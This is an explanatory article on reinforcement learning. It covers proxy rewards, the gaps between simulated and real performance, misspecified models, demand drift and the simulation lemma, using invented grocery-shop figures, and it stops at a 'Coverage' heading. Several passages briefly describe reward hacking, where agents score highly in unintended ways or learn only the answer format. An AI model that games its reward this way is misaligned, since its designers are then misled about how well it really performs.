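# Reward maximisation and real-world performance: why models of the environment are imperfect and how to evaluate learned agents

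## What does a learned agent maximise, and how does that differ from what its designers want?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it to control robots, manage warehouse stock and train language models that write code. The program usually learns in a stand-in for the world where it will later work, such as a physics simulation, a replay of old sales records or a set of practice tasks with automatic marking. For the score, designers choose something a computer can count and hope that it tracks what they want. Both the training environment and the score are inexact, so a program can score well in training and do worse in use.

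### The basic terms, in a small shop

A program that restocks a small grocery shop is an example of an *agent*. Everything it deals with but does not control, such as shelves, suppliers and customers, is its *environment*. Every Monday the agent receives the *state*, a description of the stock on the shelves, the deliveries on their way, the date and the weather forecast. It then takes an *action*, which here is an order, such as forty pints of milk and no umbrellas. A week later, the shop is in a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. In this example, the owner has set the reward to the week's takings minus payments to suppliers.

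The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions from what it has observed. "Top the milk up to forty pints" is a policy, and so is a large neural network that turns a long list of numbers into an order. The training algorithm tries orders, records the rewards that follow, and changes the policy to make the orders that led to high rewards more likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the same process for robots and defines the policy as a probability distribution over actions, so the agent may act differently in the same state.

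An order that pays well this week can hurt the next one, so the agent maximises a total over time. This total is the *return*:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the first week's reward, $r_2$ the second week's, and so on. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one order would bring in 100 this week and nothing the next, while another would bring in 80 and then 40 (all the shop's figures are invented). The first order has a return of 100 whatever the discount factor. The second has a higher return, 80 + 36 = 116, with $\gamma = 0.9$, but a lower one, 92, with $\gamma = 0.3$. Customers and weather vary, so the same policy gives a different return each time it runs. The agent maximises the *expected return*, which is the average over all the ways things could go. The owner's wishes affect this calculation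 only through the reward.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that restocks products for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. By October 2025 it was restocking every product the company sold on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The state includes the product's category, its supplier, coming promotions, and the stock on hand and in transit. The action is an order quantity. The reward combines two penalties, one for the share of days that end with the product out of stock and one for the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this reward is not profit.

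Inventory theory has a more direct formula, with one charge for each unit of unmet demand and another for each unit left over. Xie and colleagues explain that the company does not use it because both charges are hard to estimate and nobody can directly observe the sales lost when a product is out of stock. The company instead uses a score based on what it can measure. Such a score is a *proxy reward*, which the agent is trained to maximise as a stand-in for what the designers want.

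### Language-model agents

A language model that repairs software fits the same description, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The state is the instruction plus a record of every tool use so far and its result. An action is one more use of a tool, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a program. The agent receives a single reward at the end, which is 1 if the repaired code passes all its unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) and 0 otherwise.

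*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same description to text generation, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of getting the answer right, so maximising it means passing the check as often as possible.

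A tool-using agent's environment is software. *ProgAgent* (2026) lists its contents as databases, files and executable tools, which the agent observes only partially. Similarly, the shop agent has the figures for falling milk sales but no record of the rival that opened across the road. In training, the databases and files are usually practice copies, which serve the same purpose as a simulated warehouse does for a stock agent.

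A pass-or-fail reward measures only the final result. Huang and colleagues note that an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly, or introduces a bug and later fixes it, can still earn the full 1. An orderly attempt that fails at the last step earns the same 0 as a hopeless one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, extend the point to the other common ways of scoring language models. Human ratings, AI judges' verdicts and automatic checks all reduce a complex aim to a simple score, so different behaviours end up with the same mark.

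Designers sometimes train an agent on a different score from the one they care about because it is easier to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and tried three rewards. The reward that gave credit only for exactly correct answers did worst, even when the researchers graded the finished models on exactly correct answers. Rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words did better, probably because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt scores 0. A proxy that differs from the designers' aim can therefore be a reasonable choice, but someone still has to check how far it has led the agent away from that aim.

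### Three quantities and two gaps

Suppose the owner trains the agent in a *simulator*, which can be any stand-in for the real environment. Engineers build some simulators by hand and train others, called *world models*, on data. The finished policy then has three different results, which are easy to confuse.

The first is the agent's proxy reward in the simulator, say 120 a week. The second is its proxy reward in the real shop, where takings are only 90 because the simulator had every lorry arriving on time and real lorries are sometimes late. The third is the *real outcome*, the result the owner cares about, measured in the real shop. Refunds on stale bread cost 10 a week, and the owner estimates the lost future spending of customers who have stopped coming at another 20, which leaves a real outcome of 60.

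Write $P_{\text{sim}}$ for the proxy reward in the simulator, $P_{\text{real}}$ for the proxy reward in the real environment and $O_{\text{real}}$ for the real outcome. Subtracting the middle quantity and adding it back changes nothing, so

$$P_{\text{sim}} - O_{\text{real}} = (P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}}) + (P_{\text{real}} - O_{\text{real}}).$$

The first bracket is the *model gap*, the difference in the same score between two environments. The second is the *reward gap*, which is the difference between two measures of performance in one environment. In the shop, 120 − 60 = (120 − 90) + (90 − 60), so each gap is 30. The equation holds by algebra for any agent, provided all three quantities are on the same scale.

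The two parts need different fixes. If the simulator had included late lorries, it would have forecast 90 for the same orders, but the owner would still have ended the week with 60. Subtracting refunds from the reward would not add late lorries to the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes this case for robots. Three of its four kinds of mismatch concern the simulated world: how objects move, what the sensors report, and which situations come up. The fourth concerns the definition of success. Its example is a check that credits a robot for pushing a part in to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A better simulator would not help, because the same check would also pass that part on a real workbench.

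Both gaps can arise at Alibaba. Xie and colleagues trained their agent on replayed sales records with fixed delivery times, and had to estimate demand for the days when a product had run out. In use, delivery times vary and the demand is real. They judge that the simple model was good enough, and that the ease of training on it outweighed the loss of realism. Their evidence is that, in live operation after the main rollout in April 2025, domestic products spent on average two days less in stock than under a simulated run of the old system, with no distinguishable change in how often they ran out. These are good results on the proxy reward in the real environment, $P_{\text{real}}$, but neither measure shows the effect on profit.

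### Gaps with opposite signs

Either gap can be negative. For example, with the same policy and the same real shop, the owner could have used a simulator that left out the commuters from a nearby bus stop and forecast takings of only 60.

| Invented weekly figures | Optimistic simulator | Gloomy simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward in the simulator | 120 | 60 |
| Proxy reward in the real shop | 90 | 90 |
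| Real outcome | 60 | 60 |
| Model gap | 30 | −30 |
| Reward gap | 30 | 30 |
| Total gap | 60 | 0 |

With the gloomy simulator, the forecast of 60 matches what the shop makes only because two errors cancel. The simulator leaves out the commuters, so it forecasts takings of 60 when they are really 90, and the reward leaves out refunds and lost customers, which cost 30. If the bus stop moves and takings fall to 60, the shop makes 30 against a forecast of 60. Adding the commuters to the simulator makes it more accurate, but raises the forecast to 90 and widens the total gap from 0 to 30. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that either the simulator or the reward is right, and to check them separately the owner has to measure the middle quantity, the shop's actual takings.

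The sum also depends on that common scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the same signed difference between proxy and true reward, and warns that it changes with the proxy's units and zero point. He recommends also reporting the two values separately. The shop's unit is money, although the 20 for lost customers is an estimate. For a coding agent, both values could be shares of tasks: those where its code passes the tests, and those where an experienced reviewer would accept the code. The reviewer can be wrong too. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation, and asks researchers to state what their independent check actually measures.

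A large reward gap is not always harmful. If the reward omitted only a fixed rent of 30 a week, the gap would be 30 under every policy, and the best ordering policy would stay the best. Refunds, however, depend on what the agent orders. An agent that fills the shelves with bread near its date may raise both takings and refunds. The reward gap matters most when it changes which policy is best. In those cases the agent may be able to score highly in a way the designers did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*.

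The names of these gaps vary. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses "reward gap" for a difference between the rewards in the simulator and the real system, which the definitions above count as part of the model gap. Theorists also split the total gap in a different order. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves an upper limit on the difference between an agent's return in a learned model and its true return, with one term for errors in the reward and one for errors in the dynamics (how states follow one another). The proof applies the true reward to the simulated events. For the shop, that would mean counting refunds and lost customers in a simulator that contains neither. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) derives a similar two-part limit for language-model agents in synthetic environments. Because such limits add up the sizes of the errors and ignore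 their signs, they can show how large the total error could be but not whether two errors are cancelling.

### What a training curve reports

During training, engineers plot the agent's average reward against the number of updates to its policy. Each point comes from runs that the agent has just made in the training environment, scored with the training reward. The curve is therefore an estimate of $P_{\text{sim}}$ and nothing else. No late lorry and no refund enters it, so it would look the same whether the two gaps were small or enormous. (An agent that learned in the live shop would produce a curve of $P_{\text{real}}$, still without the refunds.)

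The reward curve can mislead even as a record of progress on the practice tasks. One of the rewards that Jayadas and colleagues tested pays 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. A model that learned only the format would raise its average from 0 to 0.1 without getting any more answers right. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore plots both the training reward, which includes part marks for pieces of a proof, and the share of unseen problems on which the whole program passes verification. On one task, the part marks helped the model raise that share from 3.1% to 68.8%. The training reward alone would not have shown whether the model was writing more correct programs or only collecting more part marks.

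*CircuitLens* (2026) compares ways of choosing practice problems for mathematical reasoning. The selection with the lowest reward at the end of training, 0.265, led to the best score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18, which is too weak to suggest that low reward is a good sign. Some of the negative correlation is also expected, because harder practice problems lower the reward regardless of what the model learns from them. Still, these results make training reward a poor way to choose between runs that practised on different problems.

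Unseen problems are a better test than the training curve, but they usually come from the same kind of environment and are marked automatically in much the same way. The shop's equivalent is a replay of a year's sales that the agent never trained on, in which the lorries still arrive on time. The owner has to let the agent place real orders to learn the second quantity, and count refunds and see which customers come back to learn the third.

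## Why can no model of an environment be exactly right?

A chess program can have an exact model of its environment because people wrote the rules of chess and the rules are short. Engineers have no such rules for a grocery shop, a warehouse or a busy road, so they have to estimate how these places work. Their estimates go wrong because records are limited and leave out some causes, the chosen form of model may be too simple, the world changes, and people respond to what the agent does.

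### Limited records

Suppose a cream cake sells on half of all days. An owner who estimates that rate from 100 days of records will typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points, and needs 400 days of records to halve the error. More records reduce this kind of error, but they may not fill gaps. If the owner has never ordered more than sixty pints of milk in a week, even ten years of records will contain no week with an order of eighty.

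Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem on cartpole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained models on data that an agent had collected while learning the task, then tested them across the full range of positions and movements. Errors across the full range rose quickly during training, even while predictions for situations like the training data were still improving. Engineers who fit a model before designing a controller traditionally run the machine through its full range first. An agent that has to learn from few trials lacks this coverage because it spends most of them on routes towards the reward.

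### When no setting is correct

Fitting a model means choosing values for its parameters, such as the height and slope of a line that relates price to sales. If real sales follow a curve, no height and slope will be correct. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Jewson notes that collecting more data generally does not remove the effect of misspecification.

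A learner with such a model still settles on something. It usually ends up at the setting with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the real process:

$$K(g, p_\theta) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the real probability of a result $y$, and $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every result, and large when the model assigns a low probability to results that happen often.

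The classic result concerns Bayesian learners, which spread their belief over many settings and shift it as data arrive. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that belief ends up confined to a particular set of settings but need not settle on a single one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that belief gathers near the settings with the smallest divergence. Much the same holds for learners that pick the setting under which the records are most probable, a result that *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) credits to White in 1982.

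Jewson explains that belief keeps narrowing around the closest setting as data accumulate, so a learner can become very confident in a model that is wrong. The logarithm also makes the closest setting sensitive to rare events. For example, if a coach party once bought 300 pints of milk and the model treated that as almost impossible, that one week can change the estimates a lot.

When a learner also acts, the setting of its model that fits best depends on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a seller who believes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If the true relation is a curve, the best-fitting line depends on the price the seller charges. Changing the price therefore changes the line, and yet another price may then look best. They prove that if the seller's behaviour settles down, it does so where the price is the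 best one given the line and the line is the closest fit given the price. But it may not settle down. In a special case of this example, Nyarko had earlier found that there was no single price at which the seller would stay.

### Accurate predictions and poor decisions

The model closest to the environment can lead to worse decisions than another model in the same class. Suppose half the shop's days are market days. On those days a bundle of newspapers sells with probability 0.9 and a cream cake with probability 0.8. On other days the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The model can store separate figures for market days and other days for only one product, and must use the average, 0.5, for the other. The owner has stocked both products every day for years, so there are plenty of records.

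| Invented daily figures | Separate figures for newspapers | Separate figures for cake |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from real newspaper sales | 0 | 0.37 |
| Divergence from real cake sales | 0.19 | 0 |
| Total divergence | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Average profit on cake | 0 | 1 |

The learner chooses separate figures for newspapers because they reduce the total divergence more. Those figures don't increase the shop's profit, since the supplier fully refunds unsold newspapers and the shop can order them every day without losing money. A cake costs 6, sells for 10 and is thrown away if unsold, so stocking one is profitable on average only if its chance of selling is above 60%. A shop using the better predictor never stocks cake, because the predicted chance is 50% every day. If it used the worse predictor, it would stock cake on market days and make an average of 2 on each of those days, or 1 a day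 overall.

Lambert and colleagues call this problem *objective mismatch*. Engineers train a model to predict well and then use it to earn reward, but the model that predicts best may not earn the most reward. They compared 1,000 cartpole models and found no clear relation between a model's accuracy over the whole range of situations and the reward it led to. The relation was stronger when they measured accuracy only along the path of an expert controller.

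They also took a cartpole model that led to a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. By changing only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, they cut the reward to 98 while its measured accuracy slightly improved. Because they searched for a bad model, the result shows that such models exist close to good ones, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) gave broader evidence that the mismatch matters in practice in their survey of later research, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They reported that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen.

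The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small model that predicts camera images. The model may devote its capacity to the background, which fills most of the picture, and miss a small moving object that the agent needs to avoid.

### Hidden causes that change

Once the agent in the example stops stocking cake, it stops receiving records of cake sales. If cake later becomes popular on every day of the week, its data will not show the change. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Amazon, and opens with the example of a store that keeps placing its old orders and sells out. The retailer learns that everything in stock was sold, but cannot tell whether a larger order would have sold too.

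The simulator contains the average result of each action in each recorded situation. Results also depend on things that no record contains, such as the strength of demand in the neighbourhood. The averages stay correct as long as the mix of strong and weak demand stays the same, but become wrong when the mix drifts. If the operator updates each average using only new results for that action in that situation, the average for an action that nobody tries stays at its old value indefinitely.

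Parikh and colleagues prove that without drift, no way of collecting more data can beat the policy that is best in the simulator. With drift, the loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs. Their proof uses a deliberately simple case that translates easily to the shop. The usual milk order always earns the same. A larger order at first earns 10 a week less, but its earnings rise by 1 for every week in which the shop sticks with the usual order. After ten weeks the two are equal. An owner who knew all this and had fifty weeks to plan for would switch at week 30, and earn 20 a week more for the remaining 20 weeks, or 400 in total. Over ninety weeks the best switch would come at week 50 and gain 40 a week for 40 weeks, which is 1,600. In general, if earnings rise by $D$ a week, the orders become equal after $T_0$ weeks and the shop runs for $N$ weeks, the loss from never switching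 is at least

$$D\left(\frac{N - T_0}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{D}{4}.$$

The small final term accounts for switches having to happen at whole weeks. Updating the simulator more often does not reduce the loss, because the usual order keeps earning exactly what the simulator predicts.

Some drift is easier to find. If the operator knows how each level of demand affects sales at every order size, sales at the usual order sizes may be enough to work out the new mix of demand levels, and therefore what a larger order would earn. Otherwise, the operator has to try a different order, which loses money if demand has not changed. Parikh and colleagues put a lower limit on this loss. Suppose each trial order loses at least 10 when the old policy is still best. A method that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and misses a real change 20% of the time must then lose at least 10 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 7.5 on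 average when demand has not changed.

The four strategies compared here differ in how much simulated loss the operator will accept to learn. The test simulated a fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones for 1,024 days, with six possible order sizes. The table gives results for the case where mistakes are expensive because unsold goods soon lose their value, and where demand rises across the fleet beyond what can be seen directly from the old orders. Each figure is the median gain over keeping the original policy, across five speeds of change.

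| Strategy | New data used | Limit on simulated loss | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original policy | None | Zero | 0% |
| Passive adaptation | Sales from the current policy's orders | Zero | 51% |
| Exploration | Sales from other orders, at any machine and time | None | 35% or 50%, depending on the algorithm |
| Experimentation | Sales from random orders, on a sample of machines for a fixed period | Fixed budget | 72% |

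Passive adaptation did well here partly because the researchers gave it the true effect of each level of demand on sales, which a real retailer would have to estimate. When the shift reached only two of the nine zones, passive adaptation was the best strategy, gaining 12 to 18% at every speed of change except the slowest, while exploration did worse than the original policy. When mistakes cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3%.

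The strategies differed most when demand had not changed and mistakes were expensive. Experimentation lost about 2% of the original policy's value in most of these runs. One exploration algorithm fell 16 to 30% below the original policy, and the other fell 87 to 96% below. Experimentation is therefore the safer choice when mistakes are expensive and the operator does not know whether anything has changed. Its advantage is less certain in small or unstable systems. With 27 machines and a shift that reversed every 256 days, its lead over passive adaptation fell to 2%. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and estimating how much value testing would lose, but choosing tests by their simulated benefit worked no better than choosing them at random.

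### People who respond to the agent

In the cases so far, demand changes independently of the model, but the model can also cause demand to change. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying a predictive model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, an American property website whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

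The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this feedback made economic forecasts invalid. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his argument and the reply that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. For example, a road might have a 30-minute delay when nobody issues a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay might send enough drivers elsewhere to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes would be wrong because it would cut the delay to 15, but a forecast of 20 would produce a delay of 20.

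Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them. He also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the shop, if the model forecasts that nobody will buy cake, the agent orders none and the forecast comes true. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to trust a model's advice when its predictions affect the outcome.

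An agent's actions can have the same effect without any published forecast. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) simulated a service station where each customer pays $1, slow service is free and fast service costs 50 cents per time step. Slow service damages the station's reputation, so fewer customers come. One agent estimated the arrival rate while serving slowly and assumed it was fixed, so it never sped up. Another considered serving a few customers fast to see whether income rose, but also stayed slow. Reputation depended on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, so a few fast services probably made little difference. A third agent, which started with optimistic estimates of actions it had rarely tried, eventually learned that fast service brought the customers back.

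### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, give a more general reason. Their *big world hypothesis* is that for many problems the world is far larger than any agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data, as Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, wrote when Javed lectured on the hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton points out that the world contains many other agents, each with a mind of its own. A shop's customers alone are more complicated than its ordering program. He concludes that agents must keep learning, adjusting a rough model to whichever part of the world they are in.

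*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent's model has to fit inside the environment it models. A ten-bit memory can hold 1,024 different descriptions, but a world made up of that memory and one more bit has 2,048 possible states, so the memory cannot have a separate description for each. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a related point formally. They treat the agent as a finite program running inside a larger computation and show that, whatever its size, there are some behaviours it cannot produce. They also prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning. That proof applies only to a goal they designed, which rewards behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's past, so it does not cover an agent whose goal is profit.

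Dong and colleagues prove that a simple agent can learn to perform with some competence in any environment, in a time that does not depend on the environment's complexity. The counting argument therefore does not show that a large world makes every task hard. The limit on the agent's final loss depends on how much its simplified description of the situation distorts the value of each action. Their service-station agent recorded only whether a customer was present and had no model of reputation, yet it found the better policy.

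Sutton and Javed's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulators after trials on real roads, and that an agent should learn to make such corrections itself. He has a fair point that this process is expensive and relies on people to notice the errors. His reply also implies that a simulator can be good enough for a demanding task if people keep repairing it. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the wider claim, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

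### Models that are right about enough

If a model cannot include everything, its designers can try to include what matters for decisions. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should spend it this way, and sets out a precise condition. Let $v$ be a function that gives each state a value, such as the future profit expected from it. For each state, compute the expected reward from one step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, first in the model and then in the real environment. The model is *value equivalent* if the two always agree:

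$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The equation has to hold for every policy in one set and every value function in another, both chosen by the designer. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models trained this way can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. If the shop buys eggs in mixed boxes and customers do not care about colour, a model can leave out how many are brown and still predict profits perfectly. Grimm argues that the same principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go with a model it built itself.

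This is a good answer to the demand for an exact model, but it depends on choosing the right policies in advance. If the agent considers ordering brown eggs separately, the model lacks a necessary number. Training makes this likely because its purpose is to find policies that nobody has tried. Lambert and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they trained cartpole models to be most accurate near the best path. The method helped when data were scarce, but they had to know the best path beforehand.

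Checking the condition also requires comparing the model with the real environment, and the data for that may be missing. In the milk example, the old simulator perfectly predicts the earnings of the usual order, so it is value equivalent for the policy in use, but it is wrong about the larger order that has become better. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, similarly argues that fitting a model closely to the current policy's data is tolerable for a single fixed task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

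Finally, "value" here means value under the reward the designers wrote down. If that reward leaves out refunds on stale bread, a value-equivalent model need not represent stale bread. When the owner later corrects the reward, the model may also need rebuilding.

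## How much performance can a small model error cost?

The *simulation lemma* gives an upper limit on how far a model's errors can change an agent's score. It compares one fixed policy in the simulator and in the real environment, with the same reward in both, so it limits the model gap but not the reward gap. The limit rises steeply with the length of the task. On a long task, an error of one percentage point per step can halve the reward or leave it unchanged, depending on which part of the simulator is wrong.

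### Measuring the error in one step

Take a walking robot that earns 1 for every step it begins upright. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and a fall ends all further reward. The simulator leaves falls out, so it puts the chance of staying upright at 100% when it is really 99%. *Total variation distance* measures the difference between two such sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - q(s')|$$

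Here $p(s')$ and $q(s')$ are the real and simulated probabilities that the next state is $s'$. For the robot, they differ by 0.01 for staying upright and by 0.01 for falling, so the distance is half of 0.02, or 0.01. The distance is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical and 1 when no next state is possible under both.

The proof below uses the fact that if a quantity always lies between 0 and $M$, its averages under $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $M$ times this distance. For example, if every state is worth between 0 and 100, moving 1% of the probability changes the average by at most 1, as when it moves from a state worth 100 to a state worth 0.

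### The simulation lemma, step by step

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma while working out how long a learner must explore before it can trust its own model. Their version required every single transition probability to be nearly right. A more convenient version averages the error over the situations that the policy reaches in reality. Let $e_t$ be the expected total variation distance between the simulated and real next states at step $t$ of a real run. The average one-step error is

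$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(e_0 + \gamma e_1 + \gamma^2 e_2 + \dots)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, as it does in the return, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the lemma is

$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{real}}$ are the policy's expected returns in the simulator and in reality.

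The derivation starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. This holds in both environments:

$$V_{\text{real}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')], \qquad V_{\text{sim}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]$ then splits the difference in two:

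$$V_{\text{sim}}(s) - V_{\text{real}}(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{real}}(s')]$$

The first part is the effect of one wrong prediction at the current step. The second is the original difference one step later, starting from the state the real environment produced. Repeating the split at every later step leaves a sum of the effects of single wrong predictions along a real run. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives this sum as an exact identity.

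Only the last step of the derivation uses an inequality. No state can be worth more than $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$, so a wrong prediction at step $t$ changes the expected value of the next state by at most $e_t R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up these amounts with their discounts gives $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ times $e_0 + \gamma e_1 + \gamma^2 e_2 + \dots$, and that last sum equals $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound with an extra factor of 2, because its rewards run from $-R$ to $R$, which doubles the range of possible values.

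One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore arises because a single wrong prediction can lose all future reward, and the other is the effective number of steps at which the simulator can go wrong, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The remaining factor of $\gamma$ appears because the first reward arrives before any prediction matters.

An error in the predicted reward is multiplied by only the second factor, because mispredicting one reward does not change what happens next. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in every predicted reward shifts the return by at most 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) includes both kinds of error in one bound.

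Many tasks have a fixed length and no discounting. If a task lasts $H$ steps and each pays up to $R$, a wrong prediction at the first step puts $H-1$ later rewards at risk, one at the second step puts $H-2$ at risk, and so on. With an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, the total is

$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \varepsilon R\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this bound. If the agent instead receives a single score at the end, between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the bound is $R_{\max}$ times the sum of the expected one-step errors. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) uses this form of the bound for a simulated city and proves it by comparing the real and simulated runs side by side. The runs start out identical, and the chance that they ever differ is at most the sum of the one-step errors.

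### What an error of 1% can cost

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. An average error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, which rules out almost nothing. The average error has to fall to 0.0001 to bring the bound down to about 1.

The loss can reach the bound of 99. Suppose the real robot always falls at the end of its first step, while the simulated one walks for ever. The simulator predicts a return of 100, but the robot earns 1. The simulator is wrong about only one situation, standing at the start, which has a weight of 0.01 in the average. For the rest of the run the robot lies on the floor, as the simulator would correctly predict for a robot that had fallen. The average error is therefore 0.01, and the loss is exactly 99.

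The robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step does better. The simulator again predicts 100. In reality, each later reward is discounted by 0.99 and also has to survive another 1% risk, so the return is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50.3$$

Half the predicted return is missing because the simulator left out an event that happens once in a hundred steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a two-state example of this kind to show that their own bound cannot be improved. They assume that the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, which is stricter than a limit on the average. For $R = 1$ and a correct reward, they prove

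$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The original bound is larger because it counts the same probability of error more than once, as if a robot that had already fallen could fall again and lose its future reward twice.

| Largest error in any situation | Original bound | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
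| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large only when the error is large, and both bounds are then too loose to be much use. When the error is small enough for the bounds to be informative, the original formula is almost as good.

### Errors that cost nothing

Suppose the simulator models falls correctly but omits a warning light that has a 1% chance of coming on at each step and then stays on. While the light is off, the total variation distance is again 0.01. The light affects neither the robot's movement nor its reward, so the simulated and real returns are equal.

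In Jiang's identity, a wrong prediction matters only if it moves probability between states of different value. A simulator can therefore leave out the light, just as the shop's value-equivalent model could leave out the colour of the eggs. Dann and colleagues' example of such a detail is a television showing static in the background. Total variation distance does not depend on value, so it counts the missing light and the missing fall alike.

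### Coverage

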